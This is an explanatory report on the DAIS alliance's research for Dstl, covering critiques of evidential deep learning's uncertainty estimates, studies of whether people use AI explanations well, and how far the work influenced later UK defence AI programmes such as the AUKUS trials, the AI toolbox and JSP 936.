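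Sensoy and colleagues trained their network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, so every answer it could give was wrong. They also trained it on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both tests, its predictions were much more uncertain than those of a standard network and several established alternatives. On familiar kinds of image, it was almost as accurate as the best competitor, scoring 99.3% against 99.5% on digits and 83% against 84% on the five CIFAR-10 classes used in training. When the researchers altered images to induce errors, it was not the most accurate network, but its uncertainty was high when it was wrong, while the others remained overconfident.

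### Criticism of the uncertainty estimates

These tests show that the score rises on strange inputs. Epistemic uncertainty should also fall as a network sees more relevant data, and critics have concentrated on this. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that a training label records what was in a picture, not how uncertain the network should have been. In their example, a learner estimates how often a coin lands heads. If the loss averages the errors of all the probabilities the learner treats as possible, the learner minimises it by placing complete confidence in a single value, whether it has seen ten tosses or 100,000.

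A penalty for moving away from "I don't know" restrains this confidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends largely on the penalty's weight. In a simulation with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, for certainty, to about 10, for complete ignorance. After 100,000 tosses, uncertainty was 4.9 with a weight of 10 and 1.6 with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.00001, it was 0 after only ten tosses. The penalty applies to every training example, so adding examples does not dilute it as it would dilute a starting assumption in ordinary Bayesian statistics.

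Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs, which treat the entropy of complete certainty as zero when it is minus infinity, but they reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They proved that, for a large family of evidential methods, training pushes the network towards a fixed amount of total evidence, which the designer sets through the penalty. If that amount is 9, the ideal network assigns evidence of (9, 0, 0) to an unmistakable example of the first class. The uncertainty for that example is 0.25 whether the network has trained on a thousand images or a million. In their experiments, accuracy rose with more data while the reported epistemic uncertainty barely changed.

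The exact formula does not cover the squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues argue that a similar result holds for that loss, but they describe its penalty as applying to evidence for every class, whereas the original penalises only evidence for wrong classes. The proof therefore applies more strongly to close relatives of the alliance's method than to the method itself. Bengs and colleagues' objection about labels also applies to the original method.

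Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods can detect unfamiliar inputs. They explain that the methods learn to give familiar images a high evidence total and other images a low one, much as an existing type of detector does. This would be enough to warn the analyst about the new camouflage. But after the coalition had retrained the classifier, the evidence total would not show whether the classifier had learned the new pattern from ten images or ten thousand.

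Their remedy is to train several networks on different samples of the data, then train one more network to reproduce the range of their answers. Where the samples contain enough relevant data, the networks agree and the uncertainty falls. This method was among the best in their tests, but it needs more computing power for training. It may still suit the edge fairly well, since a field device would run only the final network.

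Defenders of evidential learning have partly conceded the point. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the method from Bayesian statistics and accept that its uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They interpret it as uncertainty about one input's class probabilities when the network's parameters are fixed. This gives the score a consistent meaning but omits uncertainty about the parameters, which is where a shortage of training data should appear. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method despite the criticism and cites Meinert and colleagues, who regard it as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure.

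*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a way to check any such estimate against outcomes. Suppose half the networks in a group give an event a probability of 60% and half give it 80%. Their mean is 70%, and their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.01. If the event happens in 70% of such cases, the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the true frequency is also 0.01, so the estimate passes the check. If it happens in 90% of them, that distance is 0.05, so the variance understated the uncertainty.

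Hoarau also proves that when a model passes this test everywhere, the spread of its predictions gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. A user who sees a well-calibrated 70% should then expect the event in 70% of cases, however much the networks' predictions differ. The spread could still help someone decide whether to collect more data, which is a different decision from whether to accept an answer.

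### Whether people use the information well

Even accurate information may not change what people do. In a 2020 paper, Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that people often defer to computers, or abandon them after a few errors, and that most people reason poorly with probabilities. They cite a survey of research on communicating uncertainty that found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions.

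Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) reviews experiments by Buçinca, Gajos and others in which explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and sometimes made them more likely to. The experimenters think participants paid little attention to the explanations. Making people decide before they saw the recommendation slightly reduced their acceptance of wrong ones, but did not significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked this arrangement least. In other studies, people felt they understood a system after reading explanations with no useful content. Miller also cites studies in which explanations did help, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the kind of explanation.

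*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the alliance's proposal. It describes an online study with a final sample of 196 participants, who each played an entrepreneur choosing software to read handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw a map of the cases where each program was uncertain, with examples. One program marked badly written digits as uncertain, and the other marked clear ones. The researchers asked whether people would trust the better program more. The study tests how people choose between programs at leisure, whereas the analyst in the camouflage example must decide whether to accept one answer from a program that someone else chose.

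Miller proposes that a system should present evidence for and against each option the user is considering, rather than recommend an answer and defend it. The analyst would see what suggests that the vehicle is a tank and what suggests that it is a lorry. Miller recommends this for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore the options, whereas the case for rapid trust calibration rests on the assumption that coalition users will often have very little time.

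## What the research changed at Dstl

Dstl scientists took part in the DAIS alliance's research, and three small projects moved some of the results towards military use. Several later British programmes have similar aims, but there is only weak evidence that the alliance influenced them.

### People and expertise

Gavin Pearson and John Melrose were among the Dstl scientists who helped lead the alliance's technical areas, and both co-wrote research. Besides the paper on trust calibration, Pearson worked on the system that lets users define complex events and on a comparison of small patterns of ties in different social groups. Melrose co-wrote a 2021 paper on networks that break apart and reconnect. When this happens, a controller that has learned by trial and error how to allocate computing services must adapt. The researchers helped it reuse earlier learning and gave it artificial examples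 to train on. DAIS ITA reports that the controller then learned almost 100 times faster, while achieving about half of the maximum performance gain.

DAIS ITA's final report lists the organisations behind each result. Dstl appears under trust, software defined coalitions and vector symbolic architectures, but not under adaptive federated learning, FastLAS, complex events or evidential deep learning. ARL appears under all of the last four except FastLAS. The lists are not a complete guide, because Pearson co-wrote a paper cited in an entry that credits only IBM and Cardiff. But they suggest that Dstl gained more direct experience of networks and trust than of the alliance's main machine learning methods.

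Pearson also wrote about AI in British defence more broadly. Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, set out what was stopping the Ministry of Defence from benefiting from AI. Jolley worked for IBM and Evans was at the Defence Academy, and the paper was funded under the DAIS agreement. It lists six needs that existing AI could not yet meet. They correspond closely to the six headings under which the alliance later grouped its AI results:

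| Unmet need in 2018 | Heading in the 2021 final report |
| --- | --- |
| AI that commanders can trust when a wrong decision would be very costly | Trusted AI |
| AI that withstands an enemy's attempts to deceive it | Resilient AI |
| AI that links people and machines spread across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace | Integrated distributed analytics |
| AI that works in new settings with very little training data | Adaptable AI |
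| AI that learns and reasons across partners with different rules and levels of trust | Distributed coalition AI |
| AI that runs on limited devices over a crowded and contested radio spectrum | Edge AI |

A senior Dstl participant described the ministry's needs and the alliance's research in much the same terms. This similarity does not show which influenced the other, because government scientists had already helped frame the alliance's research questions in 2015.

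Most of the paper concerns obstacles that the alliance was not designed to remove. Some AI was already mature enough for tasks such as logistics and maintenance. Pearson and colleagues thought that software tools and computing power were adequate in many areas, but the ministry lacked usable data, skilled staff and a suitable way to buy software. Older contracts did not always give it access to data from its own equipment. It bought ships, aircraft and vehicles as complete systems from many suppliers, which made it hard to reuse one system's data or software on another. Small companies struggled with the ministry's long standard terms, and some promising ideas could "waste away" before they reached the main equipment programme.

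The alliance's final report also counts the PhD students it trained among its outputs but does not record their later jobs. It is not safe to assume that many joined Dstl or the defence industry. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) quotes Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, as saying that relatively few British computer science graduates enter the defence sector.

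### Technology moved towards use

Dstl, IBM UK and Cardiff University worked together on three British transition projects, which DAIS ITA described in September 2021. All three came from the alliance's research on using vectors, or strings of numbers, to describe devices and tasks.

The first project reconfigured battlefield communications plans as conditions changed. The researchers demonstrated it in a simulation of the mobile networks that troops use. According to the final report, raising the technology's readiness would require a demonstration on real wireless networks.

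The second dealt with Federated Mission Networking, NATO's framework for connecting allies' networks during an operation. In the demonstration, which also ran in simulation, a commander issued an order encoded as a vector. The system used it to find military units with the required characteristics, chose the most suitable by position, and sent them instructions to communicate through a shared chat service.

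In the third project, researchers reviewed ways to turn knowledge graphs into vectors. A knowledge graph records facts as links between things, such as a unit, its equipment and its location. Converting it into vectors lets software compare those things mathematically. They submitted a paper on the unclassified part of the work, but DAIS ITA says it cannot publish details of the military application. This project may have come closer to use than the other two, but outsiders cannot confirm that without those details.

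Dstl staff also helped present the research to possible military sponsors at a showcase on 9 and 10 September 2021, in the final month of the alliance and its funding. According to DAIS ITA (2021), the showcase was meant to inform British military stakeholders and Dstl programme staff about the results, so that they could judge the work's potential and support or sponsor its transition. Pearson and Alun Preece of Cardiff presented the session on adaptable and trusted AI. Melrose presented the one on resilient networks with Alessandra Russo and Kin Leung of Imperial College London.

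The final report says that several results were "already transitioning" into civil and military development programmes, but its overview does not name them. Some of the examples elsewhere in the report involve IBM. One demonstration shrank machine learning models by 90% while keeping accuracy within 6% of the best achievable, or by 70% while keeping it within 1%. IBM's American researchers continued this work and thought it might become part of a future product. IBM also installed software on an experimental 5G network to combine the answers of several devices' models.

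Most of the AI results that DAIS ITA rated were at TRL 1 to 4. A proposal to address a message to "Soldier, Platoon 1" rather than to a network location was at level 1. Defences against dishonest partners in federated learning were at level 3, and recognition of complex events was at 3 to 4. Two IBM projects that also included research from outside the alliance had the highest ratings, 3 to 5. One was a software kit for building and updating AI on field devices, and the other was a robot that patrols a site and looks for unusual changes.

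These ratings are rough. Software defined coalitions appear at level 1 in one entry and at levels 2 to 3 in others. But all the ratings are far below the level of a system proven in operation.

DAIS ITA says that the initial methods from the research on uncertainty had been tested only on simulated and academic data, and that suitable military datasets still had to be developed. Suppliers of other defence AI also lacked data for tasks such as target recognition, so in December 2022 Dstl hosted a trial to collect data on tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and other military equipment. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a later effort to gather data for developing and validating algorithms. Researchers could use such data to help test the alliance's methods by leaving some types of vehicle out of the training set and checking whether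 the classifier reported high uncertainty for them.

### Ideas in later policy and programmes

DAIS ITA's final report says that the alliance's work on trust and uncertainty was presented at AI Fest 3, a British defence AI event, and that the AI research and development community "embraced" the concepts. It does not say who embraced them or what those people did differently afterwards. Dstl runs AI Fest to bring together people from government, industry and universities, so the presentation shows that the ideas reached a relevant audience, but it is weak evidence that the ideas changed anyone's plans.

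The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) appeared nine months after the alliance ended. The House of Commons Defence Committee summarises the strategy's four objectives as making the ministry ready for AI, adopting AI quickly and widely, strengthening the British defence AI industry, and influencing how AI develops around the world. One listed action is to collaborate internationally, which fits the alliance's work but would fit almost any defence partnership. The alliance does not appear in the Committee's list of objectives and actions.

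The following month, Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, launched the Defence Centre for AI Research, now called the AI Research Centre for Defence. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists learning from small amounts of data, understanding the limits of AI models and managing several sensors among the centre's subjects. DAIS researchers had worked on all three, but the announcement does not mention the alliance. The centre also covers war games and ethics, and many AI researchers outside the alliance were studying how to learn from little data.

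A closer match is the AI toolbox that Dstl developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations* says the toolbox should let troops choose the best AI tools from across a coalition for a mission. In November 2022, 30 British and American specialists took it to Project Convergence, a large exercise led by the US Army. The toolbox combined data from uncrewed ground and air vehicles, and let the team label data and retrain algorithms on powerful computers in the field. Four weeks later, some of the same people used it with a swarm of British drones on Salisbury Plain, retraining the AI at a ground station and updating the drones in flight.

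The toolbox also addresses trust, as the alliance aimed to. Each algorithm has a model card that describes its strengths and weaknesses, so that users can choose an algorithm and understand the risks of using it for another purpose. But the cards do not give the information about each individual answer that Tomsett and colleagues had called for.

Dstl does not mention the alliance in its account of the trials. It says they were carried out under a separate five-year agreement led by Dstl and the US Department of the Air Force, with the US Army as one of several other partners.

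AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, took the sharing of AI between allies further. Dstl organised its first AI trial, which the ministry publicised in May 2023. According to Defence Online, the three countries jointly used AI-enabled equipment to detect and track military targets in real time. They also exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. The trial tackled a problem close to the one the DAIS alliance set out to solve, and did so outside the laboratory. But countries can exchange models without using the alliance's federated learning methods, and Defence Online's account does not mention the alliance.

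The ministry issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The House of Commons Defence Committee says the rules aim to make the development and use of AI consistent across defence, and give detailed guidance on managing risk throughout a system's life. The rules and the alliance's research share the theme that people need good grounds for relying on AI. The research approached this mainly through what a system shows its user, whereas the rules set out how organisations should manage the system. The Committee does not connect the rules to the alliance's research.

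Any modern armed force would be concerned with trust, scarce data and poor connections, so similar aims could easily have arisen independently. A citation, reused software or a named researcher who moved from one programme to the next would be better evidence of influence. The 2018 paper by Pearson and colleagues has such a link, a citation of the DAIS agreement, but the published accounts of the later centre and trials do not.

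### Dstl's AI research by 2026 and the barriers to using it

As of January 2026, Dstl's public account of its work, *AI and data science*, does not name the DAIS alliance or a third ITA. It instead emphasises AUKUS, the toolbox with the US Air Force and the Alan Turing Institute. It also describes work with Google Cloud and Microsoft, and two ministry-funded centres for doctoral training at Southampton and Edinburgh. Southampton belonged to both alliances, so some academic relationships may have continued, but Dstl does not say that the new centre grew out of them.

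Some of Dstl's industrial partners have also changed. Defence Online (2022) reports that Dstl awarded a £7 million contract for AI experiments to Kainos, a Northern Irish company working with Faculty and Actica. None of the three belonged to the DAIS consortium, and neither did the four British companies that Dstl says supplied the drones and equipment for the toolbox trials.

One Dstl project, SAPIENT, became an accepted way of connecting sensors. It is a set of standards that lets sensors and AI programs from different suppliers work together. Dstl says it was evaluated in NATO trials, adopted by the ministry and industry, and published through the British Standards Institution. The DAIS alliance's vectors were more ambitious, because they were meant to connect services even if their owners described them in different terms. That could help a coalition that forms too quickly to agree on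 a standard, but SAPIENT gives suppliers a fixed specification to build to.

Military AI can take many years to develop. In 2021, as part of Dstl's work with the Royal Navy, crews on two warships tested AI that helped them detect a supersonic missile and choose a response. Dstl describes the test as the result of almost ten years of research and work with industry. On that timescale, research that was at TRL 3 or 4 in 2021 could plausibly still be in development in 2026.

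The House of Commons Defence Committee found wider problems, however. Contributors to its inquiry knew of few defence AI applications that had moved beyond small experiments and been adopted by the armed forces. The Committee concluded that there was a "say-do gap" between what the ministry said about AI and what it did. Much of this evidence came from companies and trade bodies with an interest in more defence contracts. But James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, accepted that the ministry had not reached the highest level of preparedness in every area.

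Pearson and colleagues had described many of the obstacles in 2018. The ministry still had trouble making its data available, recruiting AI specialists and buying from small companies. Its procurement system suited large pieces of equipment that take years to deliver, while AI suppliers expected to release a basic version quickly and keep improving it. The Committee took most of its evidence in early 2024 and published its report in January 2025, so the report does not cover any progress since then.

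RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, gave the Committee a further explanation. Technical knowledge of AI was concentrated in Dstl and the Defence AI Centre, which coordinates AI work across the ministry, but officials in the Navy, Army, Air Force and other commands decided what to buy. Dstl's scientists could help develop an alliance result and demonstrate it to the armed forces, but they needed one of those officials to pay for turning it into equipment.
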